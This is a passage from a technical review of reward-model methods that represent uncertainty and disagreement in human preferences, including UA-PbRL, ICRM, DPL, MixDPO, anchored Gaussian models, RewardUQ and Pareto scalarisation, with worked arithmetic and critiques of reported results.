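If a set mixes the two kinds of demonstration, the derivation gives a target only when the training data include labels that judges produced under such a mixture. Otherwise the network has to extrapolate, and only experiments can show whether its output is a sensible blend.

### A Beta distribution that counts votes

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beta distribution to describe something else. It studies agents that learn from a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Some trajectories appear in far more comparisons than others. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a tenth of the trajectory segments had at most 3 comparisons, while the most frequently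 compared segment had 1,277. An ordinary reward model can rank a trajectory highly because it won a few comparisons by luck. The paper's method, UA-PbRL (uncertainty-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), is designed to prevent this.

It places a Beta distribution over φ, the chance that a trajectory beats the average one. If the rewards are shifted so that they sum to zero, a trajectory with reward r has

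$$\phi=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+1}$$

and its reward is the log odds of beating the average. In the simplest version, every win adds one to α and every loss adds one to β. More votes make the distribution narrower, so here the concentration really is a count.

With ten judgments on each pair of the three answers, split 60/40 as before, A has 12 wins and 8 losses. Starting from Beta(1,1), the result is Beta(13, 9) for A, Beta(11, 11) for B and Beta(9, 13) for C (own arithmetic). B looks like an average answer that has been tested many times, and the three distributions don't show that A and C each come first for some judges and last for others. Because each answer's Beta distribution combines its results against all opponents into one total of wins and one of losses, it loses more of the structure of a mixed preference than a Beta distribution for a single pair does.

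When there are too many possible trajectories to count, a neural network predicts α and β instead. For each comparison a trajectory loses, the objective that Xu and colleagues print for this network subtracts the expected value of log φ, but the likelihood of a loss requires adding the expected value of log(1 − φ). Taken literally, the printed objective makes wins and losses cancel, so a trajectory with fifty of each ends up at the flat prior, the same as one that was never compared (own derivation). This may be only a mistake in the printed formula.

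The Beta distribution then serves as a prior for the reward. Write v for a trajectory's strength eʳ and v_j for that of opponent j, and let w_j and l_j be the wins and losses against that opponent. The method repeats the update

$$v\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\dfrac{\alpha}{v+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{w_j\,v_j}{v+v_j}}{\dfrac{\beta}{v+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j \frac{l_j}{v+v_j}}$$

An opponent of average reward has strength 1, so the prior acts exactly like α extra wins and β extra losses against such an opponent. If a trajectory has won all three of its comparisons, each against an average opponent, its best-fitting reward without a prior is infinite. With Beta(1,1), the update settles at a strength of (1+3)/1 = 4, or a reward of 1.39 (own arithmetic). Xu and colleagues prove that repeating the update leads to the most probable rewards from any starting point, whenever a maximum exists.

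However, they fit the prior to the same comparisons that enter the sums. In the example, counting the three wins gives a prior of Beta(4, 1), and the update then counts them again, for a strength of 7 (own arithmetic). A prior built this way restrains trajectories with few comparisons, but it also amplifies whatever those comparisons happened to show.

Xu and colleagues get a distribution of rewards by training another network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. They draw samples from this distribution, apply the update a fixed number of times to each, and train the network to match the results. They argue that the samples end up closer together when α and β are large. But their theorem implies that with enough updates, all the samples for a trajectory would reach the same reward, so their spread must depend partly on when the updating stops.

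### A policy that avoids the unknown

UA-PbRL uses the spread when it trains the policy. It maximises the average total reward over the worst 10% of outcomes, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, instead of the average over all outcomes. For example, a short route might earn 10 nine times out of ten and lose 50 otherwise, while a long route always earns 3. The short route averages 4, so an ordinary policy takes it. But it averages −50 over its worst 10% of outcomes, so the risk-averse policy takes the long route (own arithmetic). Where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, the low end of the reward distribution is lower, so the policy avoids those regions.

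Xu and colleagues tested this in mazes and simulated robot tasks where a shortcut passes through a region with random disturbances. They generated the labels by rule, and in the mazes the trajectory through the risky region was labeled as preferred 60% of the time. The disturbances scatter those trajectories, so each one resembles fewer others and gets fewer comparisons. In all three continuous mazes, UA-PbRL had the best returns in the worst tenth of episodes and spent the least time in the risky region. In one maze, it spent 5 steps there, compared with 121 for ordinary reward learning. But the results varied a lot between the four training runs. In the first maze, the return in the worst tenth of episodes was −17, with a standard deviation of 59.

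A four-legged robot task included versions of the method with one part removed.

| Method | Average return | Return in worst tenth of episodes | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model and policy | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
| UA-PbRL with a flat prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| UA-PbRL with a risk-neutral policy | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| Full UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

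Both parts contribute. The caution lowers average return somewhat compared with the ordinary method, as it also did with a simulated swimmer. On four walking and running tasks with real human labels and random penalties for risky movements, UA-PbRL had the highest return in the worst tenth of runs on every task and the highest average return on three.

The gridworld experiments give the most informative result on mixed preferences. Xu and colleagues raised the share of labels favouring the risky route from 60% to 70% and then 80%. The difference in average reward between the routes grew, while the difference in variance stayed about the same. The variance depends on how often people compared similar trajectories, but only slightly on how evenly their preferences were split.

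Xu and colleagues also trained two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, giving priority to safety. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of the untrained models on 280 test prompts from 14 categories of harm. UA-PbRL won 61.1% of the time with the smaller model and 65.7% with the larger, compared with 53.2% and 59.3% for ordinary training. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns a distribution of scores to reveal hidden context, won 60.7% and 62.9%. UA-PbRL's lead over it is one prompt for the smaller model and eight for the larger (own arithmetic). Xu and colleagues point out that the labels mostly shared one objective, safety, so there was little hidden context for that method to find.

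The paper's explanation for the safer answers is that harmful text is rare in the training data, so the reward model is unsure about it and the policy avoids it. The data were selected to contain more safe answers than harmful ones. The method penalises unfamiliar answers, whether or not they are harmful. By the same reasoning, if refusals were rare in a dataset, a risk-averse policy would avoid refusing.

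### What ICRM gives the policy

ICRM doesn't use the posterior in this way. Policy training requires a reward for each single answer, whereas a Beta posterior describes a pair, so Hong and colleagues combine the two outputs for one answer into

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{Softplus}(s)\times u$$

The current version of the paper calls this a heuristic, which is fairer than "principled extension" of the method, the description in the first version from February 2026. Like Bradley–Terry scores, the utilities have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, but the product depends on that zero point. Suppose A has a utility of 2 and a Softplus term of 1, and C has a utility of 1 and a Softplus term of 3. The posterior favours A, with μ = 0.73, but the rewards are 2 for A and 3 for C. Subtracting 3 from both utilities leaves the posterior unchanged but makes the rewards −1 for A and −6 for C, which reverses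 their order (own arithmetic).

Hong and colleagues tested the reward on mathematics. The demonstrations were eight pairs of solutions, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect solution. They trained the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with GRPO. This algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The policy generated eight answers per problem. The table gives the accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

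| Source of reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |
| ICRM, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |

ICRM leads the Bradley–Terry model by 12 of 500 problems. The standard error of each accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance (own arithmetic). The gap also disappears at λ = 0.5. The February version of the paper used another small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reported a narrower spread: 45.4% for ICRM, 44.6% for Bradley–Terry and 45.0% for the checking program.

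A learned reward can beat a program that has access to the right answer. One possible reason is that when all eight answers are wrong, the program gives them the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from, while a reward model still ranks some wrong answers above others.

Correctness is a single objective, and all eight demonstrations point the same way, so the reward in this experiment never had to represent a mixed preference. Hong and colleagues also set the KL coefficient η to zero, which favours a single top-scoring answer no matter how evenly the posterior is split.

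## What does the spread of a learned preference distribution mean?

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that A beats C because judges split evenly, or because it was trained on too little evidence about what they prefer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the standard names for these two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, such as disagreement between judges. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited evidence, and is the only one of the two that more data reduces.

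A Beta distribution over z can in principle express both. The variance of a single yes-or-no label divides into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau+1}+\frac{\tau\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau+1}$$

The first part is the variance of z, which measures uncertainty about how the judges split. The second is the randomness that would remain even if z were known exactly. For Beta(1,1) the parts are 0.083 and 0.167, and for Beta(50,50) they are 0.002 and 0.248 (own arithmetic). Each pair adds up to 0.25, but ordinary comparison data reveal only the total.

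### One label per pair reveals only the mean

If z has density q, the probability that the first answer wins is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\int_0^1 z\,q(z)\,dz=\mu$$

The probability of a single label depends on the mean of the Beta distribution but not on its concentration τ. For example, Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both predict that each outcome is equally likely. Collecting more pairs doesn't help estimate τ if each pair has one label and its own independent z, because the probability of the whole dataset is then a product of these single-label probabilities.

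ICRM's loss distinguishes between the two distributions because it averages −log z instead of taking the logarithm of the average. That distinction comes from the loss rather than the data. The previous section showed that, for a single pair, the best τ is 2 + 1/λ(N) whatever the labels are.

The same objection applies to evidential deep learning, which trains classifiers to output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. The concentration of this distribution is supposed to measure evidence. Take the ICRM loss with K classes, a flat prior and a penalty weight λ. If class k has a share p_k of the labels for some input, the best Dirichlet parameters are 1 + p_k/λ, and they add up to K + 1/λ (own derivation). With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the concentration is 20 no matter how many examples the network was trained on. Evidential methods with other losses need their own analysis,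 but they lack the same information when each input has only one label.

A real network shares its weights across inputs instead of fitting each one separately, so τ can vary from pair to pair and might still be lower for unfamiliar answers. That would be useful even if the absolute values of τ were meaningless. However, the loss acts only on training pairs, so it doesn't train the network to give a low τ elsewhere.

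On the training pairs, sharing can push τ in the wrong direction. Suppose that 16 demonstrations precede a pair that splits 60/40, and that the shared weights hold its mean at 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the best τ for that pair is about 280, compared with 162 when the mean is free to fit the split. If 95% of the judges agree and the mean is again held at 0.8, the best τ is only about 74 (own arithmetic). This happens because a mean that is too extreme produces a large loss on the occasional label for the other answer, and narrowing the distribution limits that loss. So the model can assign the most confidence to pairs where it most overstates the agreement. This calculation lets τ vary freely for each pair, and a trained network may behave differently.

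### Two labels on the same pair

Repeated labels do carry information about τ. If two judges label the same pair, the probability that they agree is

$$\mu^2+(1-\mu)^2+\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau+1}$$

The chance that two labels on the same pair agree is 67% for Beta(1,1) and 50.5% for Beta(50,50) (own arithmetic), so a developer with two labels on each of many pairs could tell the two distributions apart. τ then measures how much the split in labels varies among pairs that look alike to the network. If labelers unanimously prefer the first answer in half of those pairs and the second answer in the other half, τ should be low, because the network can't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

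A common way of using repeated labels discards this information. Developers average the votes into a soft label, the share of annotators who preferred the first answer, and use it in the usual loss in place of a yes-or-no label. That loss is linear in the share. So if a network makes the same prediction for two pairs, its total loss is the same whether annotators unanimously preferred the first answer in one pair and the second in the other, or split evenly on both (own derivation).

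Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, keeps the counts. The setting is slightly different: a language model acts as judge and predicts how a pool of human annotators would label an item. The belief about the pool is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$\alpha_k=T\,\hat q_k+c_k$$

where q̂_k is the share the judge predicts for class k, c_k is the number of human labels already in hand for that class, and T is the judge's trust, expressed as a number of labels. A regression on features of the item, fitted to the available labels, sets T. If the judge predicts 60/40, its trust is 5 and ten annotators have split evenly, the result is Beta(8, 7) (own arithmetic). Its concentration of 15 really is an amount of evidence.

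Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, with the logical relation in each pair classified by 100 annotators. The task was to choose a tenth of the items to receive another label. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, against 8.2 for total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed almost as much, 14.3. The fitted trust was about five labels for nearly every item, so the method could rank items by little except their label counts.

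### A distribution of scores for each answer

In Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning (DPL), the model gives each answer a distribution of scores, rather than giving each pair a distribution over z. It predicts a comparison by calculating how likely a score drawn for one answer is to be higher than a score drawn for the other.

In one version the distribution is Gaussian, with mean m and standard deviation δ, so that

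$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the other, the categorical version, the network assigns probabilities f(i) to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, and ties count as half a win:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_{i>j}f_1(i)f_2(j)+\tfrac12\sum_i f_1(i)f_2(i)$$

Here the spread is meant to represent hidden context, that is, the range of scores an answer would get from different judges or under different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that it does not represent a shortage of data, and it need not shrink to zero even with unlimited comparisons.

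The categorical version can do something that a single score per answer can't, which is to reproduce all three 60/40 splits in the running example. Unfortunately it can do so in several ways. With five score levels, all of these fit the data perfectly (own arithmetic):

| Fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C equally contested | 5 (60%) or 1 (40%) | 3 | 1 (60%) or 5 (40%) |
| A more contested | 5 (60%) or 1 (40%) | 3 | 2 (60%) or 4 (40%) |
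| C more contested | 4 (60%) or 2 (40%) | 3 | 1 (60%) or 5 (40%) |

The top row matches how the example was built, but the comparisons don't favour it over the others. Even that row omits the fact that the judges who rate A highly are the ones who rate C poorly, because the model draws the scores for A and C independently. The Gaussian version can't match the three splits exactly. It can get arbitrarily close, but only by giving nearly all the spread to either A or C (own derivation).

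For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with a version of r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean scores})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean scores})+\text{average variance of the scores}}$$

r² varies less than the details of the fitted distributions. In the three fits above, it is 0.040, 0.037 and 0.037 (own arithmetic). On Anthropic's comparisons, pooling the objectives lowered r², as intended. The Gaussian model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. DPL therefore detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. But the gap between the two models is as large as the effect of pooling, so an r² from one model can't serve as an absolute measure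 of disagreement.

The jailbreak test earlier in this report shows how the spread is useful. The risk-averse rows rank each response by the 0.01 quantile of its learned distribution, the score that only 1% of draws would fall below.

| Model trained on both objectives | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian DPL, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
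| Gaussian DPL, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from penalising contested answers, not from learning a distribution alone. When they ranked responses by their mean scores, both versions chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did.

In the running example, this penalty selects B under all three fits, since B always scores 3 and the low quantile of the others is 1 or 2. Between A and C, it selects the refusal under the second fit and the dangerous answer under the third, and the two tie under the first. The jailbreak test consists of such choices between a harmful response and a safe one, so the good result there must depend on something beyond the three splits, perhaps regularities that the network learned from many other prompts.

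### Probabilities over score levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses nearly the same idea as the categorical version of DPL. A language model reads an answer and assigns probabilities to a set of ordered ratings. The chance that the first answer wins is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sum_i f_1(i)\sum_{j<i}f_2(j)$$

The ordinal model counts a tie against whichever answer the judge chose, which changes what the spread means. When judges split evenly on a pair, DPL can fit the data by giving both answers a rating of 3 with certainty. The ordinal model reaches its lowest loss only by avoiding ties, so it must divide at least one answer's probability between ratings above and below the other answer's (own derivation). The same data can therefore produce no spread in DPL and a wide spread in the ordinal model.

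The paper uses the variance to represent both the model's uncertainty, which is supposed to appear as a wide distribution, and disagreement among annotators, which is supposed to appear as several peaks. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two. When the labels for a pair all agree, it rewards moving the winner's probability mass towards the top of the scale and the loser's towards the bottom, however few labels there are.

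A further training step, Region Flooding Tuning, gives the scale some fixed meaning. It uses responses labeled good, normal or bad, and concentrates the model's probability for each response in the matching part of the scale.

The version built on Qwen2.5-32B averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.3% and a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model at 68.6%. The extra training step lowered the average to 73.9%. The paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination, and the step raised that average from 68.5% to 68.9%. These scores are respectable for a reward model, but they measure how well it picks the better answer and don't test either meaning of the variance.

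### A distribution over sensitivity

MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, places the distribution somewhere else. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. An answer's score in DPO is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the starting model. If Δ is the difference between two such scores, DPO predicts a preference probability of σ(κΔ), where κ is the judge's sensitivity to the difference. DPO fixes κ in advance. MixDPO learns a distribution for it, either log-normal or gamma, and averages:

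$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\big[\sigma(\kappa\Delta)\big]$$

A wide distribution means that some comparisons are far more decisive than others. But κ is always positive, so its value never changes which answer is more likely to win. The model can therefore represent a 60/40 split only as a weak preference for A, even if the judges form two camps that are certain of opposite preferences. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers disagreement about how strongly to respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality consists of.

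A single pair isn't enough to identify the distribution of κ either. If κ is 0.1 half the time and 2 otherwise, a score difference of 1 gives a preference probability of 0.70, and so does a fixed κ of 0.86. At a difference of 5, the mixture gives 0.81 and the fixed value gives 0.99 (own arithmetic). The model therefore has to infer the distribution from the pattern across many pairs while it is also learning the score differences.

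Imai and colleagues trained two small open models on three datasets. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers from before and after preference training, on 425 test examples per dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
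| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

Five of the differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains with Pythia, for both versions on PRISM and for the gamma version on Community Alignment. The other two are losses of 11 and 17 points for the gamma version on Anthropic's data. PRISM contains judgments from over 1,500 annotators on topics including values and controversies, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the method helps most where preferences vary.

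They also report larger preference margins on PRISM for most demographic groups, where the margin is the gap in log probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. This is ambiguous evidence for pluralism, because a larger margin means that the policy favours the labelled winner more strongly, which is undesirable if people are split on the pair.

The learned variance of κ fell quickly on Anthropic's comparisons, which Imai and colleagues had chosen as a relatively homogeneous control, and stayed higher on the other two datasets. Yet DPL's r² fell to 0.53 on the same Anthropic comparisons, because half of the labels follow helpfulness and half follow harmlessness. These results are compatible because κ can't represent a reversal of direction between objectives. A low variance of κ is therefore very weak evidence of whether a dataset mixes objectives.

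### Anchoring the Gaussian model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to repair the Gaussian model. They start by proving that comparisons alone cannot determine its means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, because the number cancels in the fraction:

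$$\frac{c\,m_1-c\,m_2}{\sqrt{c^2\delta_1^2+c^2\delta_2^2}}=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2}}$$

The constant and the multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A developer therefore can't use δ to find the most contentious prompts unless the network happens to keep the scale consistent across them.

Within one prompt, neither the constant nor the multiplier affects a risk-averse ranking, since they shift or stretch every quantile alike. The problem there is having too few comparisons. With n answers, there are 2n − 2 unknowns after fixing the constant and the multiplier, but only n(n−1)/2 preference probabilities. Two answers give one equation for two unknowns, and three answers give three equations for four. There are enough equations only with four or more answers (own arithmetic), and many datasets have two per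 prompt.

The repair is to add information about single answers. Choose two thresholds, t₁ below t₂, and record for each answer whether its quality exceeds each one. This amounts to grading answers as bad, normal or good. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of exceeding threshold k is

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-t_k}{\delta}\right)$$

If we write h_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), this becomes m − t_k = δh_k. Two thresholds give two such equations, and subtracting one from the other leaves

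$$\delta=\frac{t_2-t_1}{h_1-h_2},\qquad m=t_1+\delta h_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the upper one half the time. If it exceeds the lower one 84% of the time, then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, which gives a mean m = 1 and δ = 2. If it exceeds the lower one 97.7% of the time, m is still 1 but δ is 1 (own arithmetic). The upper threshold alone could not distinguish these cases.

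Anchors would also resolve the running example. Suppose 55% of judges call A good, 5% normal and 40% bad, while 40% call C good, 5% normal and 55% bad. For B, 90% say normal and the rest are evenly divided. The formulas give B a standard deviation of only 0.6 and give A and C the same standard deviation, 15.7, correctly representing them as equally contested. They predict that A beats B 57.5% of the time, B beats C 57.5% of the time and A beats C 60.6% of the time, close to the true 60% (own arithmetic). However, a Gaussian still fits these divided judgments poorly. If no judge called A normal, q₁ and q₂ would be equal and δ would be infinite.

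Training minimises the usual loss on soft labels plus a weighted loss on the three grades. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of both functions converge to the true functions as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. In simulations with known true values, the anchored model recovered the means and the standard deviations.

The proof and the simulations assume that the grades come from the same population as the comparisons. No such grades existed for the real experiments, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an external reward model from the Skywork series or with one of two DeepSeek models acting as judge. Answers in the bottom quarter of the external scores counted as bad and those in the top quarter as good. These grades don't vary from one human judge to another. Their effect on δ reflects how hard the external model's grades are to predict,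 and δ mixes this with the human disagreement in the soft labels.

The comparisons came from four datasets with several votes per pair. Human annotators voted in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In PersonalLLM, the votes came from ten reward models, which Fang and colleagues treat as stand-ins for people with different tastes. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded every pair whose votes split evenly, so the models' data excluded the most divided pairs.

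The table shows how accurately models built on Llama-3.2-1B pick the better of two answers on the RewardBench test. The last column covers the three sources of grades.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Gaussian with two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
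| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The plain Gaussian model did no better than the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels on three of the four datasets, as one would expect if nothing constrained its variance. Adding anchors improved it in nearly every case. The gain on MultiPref was large, but the baselines there were weak, and two scored below the 50% expected from guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model reached 72.6%, the Gaussian 78.3% and the anchored versions 80.7% to 83.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the best anchored 1-billion-parameter model beat the best unanchored one by at most 1.2 points on any dataset.

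These gains have a simpler explanation than identification. The grades came from a Skywork model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so they pass on knowledge from a much better reward model. A fair test would train a model with one score per answer on the same grades, but Fang and colleagues don't include such a model among the four approaches they compare.

Without anchors, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated on HelpSteer2, which suggests that the network was encoding one quantity twice. Anchors weakened the correlation. Fang and colleagues also had a small policy write up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, used their models to select the best one, and scored the selection with a separate, larger reward model. Selecting by a low quantile worked better than selecting by a high one, so the standard deviation contained useful information. When they trained the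 policy with reinforcement learning, scores soon fell with the plain Gaussian and majority-label Bradley–Terry models but stayed stable with the anchored models.

However, the larger reward model gives one score per answer. Avoiding answers with a high δ may have helped because those answers were unfamiliar or bad. The experiments can't show that the policy treated people with differing preferences more fairly.

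### Measuring the lack of data directly

The methods that *RewardUQ* compares are meant to measure the other kind of uncertainty. The framework assumes that each answer has one true score and that the Bradley–Terry model accounts for all the randomness in the labels, so any doubt about the score must come from limited data. Under that assumption, Gaussian score models like those of Fang and colleagues measure something else, and the comparison leaves them out.

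Two of the methods train an ensemble, which is several versions of part of the network, and measure uncertainty by the spread of their scores. One varies small prediction heads on top of a fixed language model, and the other varies small sets of added weights throughout the model. A third method randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained policy and records how much the implied scores change. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, two ensemble members can make identical predictions while their scores differ by a constant, which looks like uncertainty. The ensembles therefore need a penalty that keeps scores near zero, which the paper says developers often overlook.

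The fourth method, a Bayesian linear head, shows most clearly what a measure of missing data looks like. The language model turns each answer into a vector v, and the uncertainty about its score is

$$u=\sqrt{v^{\top}H^{-1}v},\qquad H=cI+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(v_w-v_l)(v_w-v_l)^{\top}$$

where v_w and v_l belong to the winner and the loser, I is the identity matrix and the constant c comes from the prior. Swapping a winner with a loser doesn't change H. For fixed vectors, u therefore depends entirely on which answers people compared and how often, and not at all on what they chose (own derivation). It is the opposite of DPL's spread, which may stay wide with unlimited data.

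The researchers trained these methods on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, using Qwen3 models of various sizes, and tested them on RewardBench. They called a prediction confident if the two answers' score intervals didn't overlap, then rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident errors. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one training set. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head and the small-head ensemble did much better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model.

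None of these methods would detect the conflict in the running example. With enough comparisons, every member of an ensemble would learn the same gaps between the scores, and the spread would shrink to zero no matter how much the judges disagreed. A developer who wants to know both whether the model has seen enough data and whether people disagree has to estimate the two separately.

Checking those estimates is even harder. The usual calibration test takes all the pairs for which a model predicts about 70% and checks whether the favoured answer won in about 70% of them. If annotators unanimously chose the favoured answer in half of those pairs and split 40/60 against it in the other half, the model would pass even though its prediction was wrong for every pair (own arithmetic). Detecting this error requires repeated labels on the same pairs.

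## How do Pareto methods represent trade-offs, and which blends do they miss?

Pareto methods keep a separate score for each objective. With M objectives, an answer y to a prompt x gets a vector reward

$$\mathbf r(x,y)=\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_M(x,y)\big)$$

In the experiments below, each component of the score vector usually comes from its own reward model, which the researchers take as given. The score vectors determine which answers lie on the Pareto front, but not which of them to give. To choose one, a developer needs a weight vector w and a scalarisation, a rule that combines the scores and weights into one number. The usual rule is linear, a weighted sum of the scores.

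### Answers that no weighted sum selects

In the running example, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. Answer A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.4 whatever the weights are. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always beats B.

All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves that line outwards until it reaches the last answer. B lies behind the line from A to C, so it is never the last answer reached. Answers on the front that maximise the sum for some choice of weights are called supported, so B is unsupported. If B were at (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6 (own arithmetic).

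Since no weight selects B, any w above 0.5 gives A and any w below 0.5 gives C. A user who asks for 51% helpfulness and 49% harmlessness therefore gets the full dangerous answer.

The Chebyshev rule can select B. It starts from an ideal point z that is at least as good as every answer on every objective, here (1, 1), and picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_y\;\max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i-r_i(x,y)\big)$$

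At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 for B and 0.5 for both A and C. This value is lowest for B at every w between 0.375 and 0.625 (own arithmetic).

More generally, any answer on the front that falls short of z on every objective is a winner for some weights. Weights proportional to 1/(zᵢ − rᵢ) work, because they make the answer's weighted shortfalls all equal. Another answer with a smaller maximum weighted shortfall would have to be better on every objective, which is impossible if the first is on the front.

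The rule has its own defects. It scores each answer only on its worst objective, so an answer at (0.4, 0.7) ties with B at equal weights, although it is as helpful as B and less harmful. The choice also depends on the position of the ideal point z. With z at (2, 1), A wins at equal weights (own arithmetic).

### A balanced answer or a balanced average

Training algorithms score policies by their average vector reward, J(π), rather than scoring single answers. A policy that always gives B gets (0.4, 0.4), while one that gives A and C half the time each gets (0.5, 0.5). Because the mixed policy scores higher on both objectives, always giving B is not on the Pareto front of policies, even though B is on the Pareto front of answers.

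If a policy can mix any two other policies in any proportion, the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on its front then maximises some weighted sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give this mixing as the condition for weighted sums to cover the whole front, provided the weights are all positive, but they call it an idealisation for any single network.

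Even under this condition, the weights don't determine the mixture. In the example, the Pareto front of policies is the whole line from A to C. A weight above 0.5 always gives A, and at exactly 0.5 all the mixtures tie. The KL penalty breaks the tie. With a uniform starting policy and η = 0.1, equal weights give A and C 42% each and B 16% (own arithmetic). B can be the most common answer only if the starting policy favours it.

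The Chebyshev rule doesn't select B when it is applied to averages. At equal weights, the coin flip between A and C has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25, against 0.3 for always giving B. The rule selects B only if one computes the shortfall of each answer first and then averages, which gives 0.5 for the coin flip and 0.3 for B (own arithmetic). A weighted sum gives the same result in either order.

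Most of the fronts in this literature plot averages over test prompts, so a point in the middle doesn't show that any individual answer is balanced. A policy that refuses at random can land near the middle, as would one that helps fully with half of all prompts and refuses the other half. Random refusal does little good when the question is dangerous, because the user can ask again.

### One model per weight vector, or a merger of a few

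The oldest approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a separate policy on the weighted sum of the rewards for each weight vector. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs and 101.94 GPU hours to cover eleven weight vectors with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Rewarded Soups (2023) reduces this to one run per objective. In Lee and colleagues' summary, it trains an expert policy for each objective and then averages the experts' parameters:

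$$\theta(\mathbf w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta^{(m)}$$

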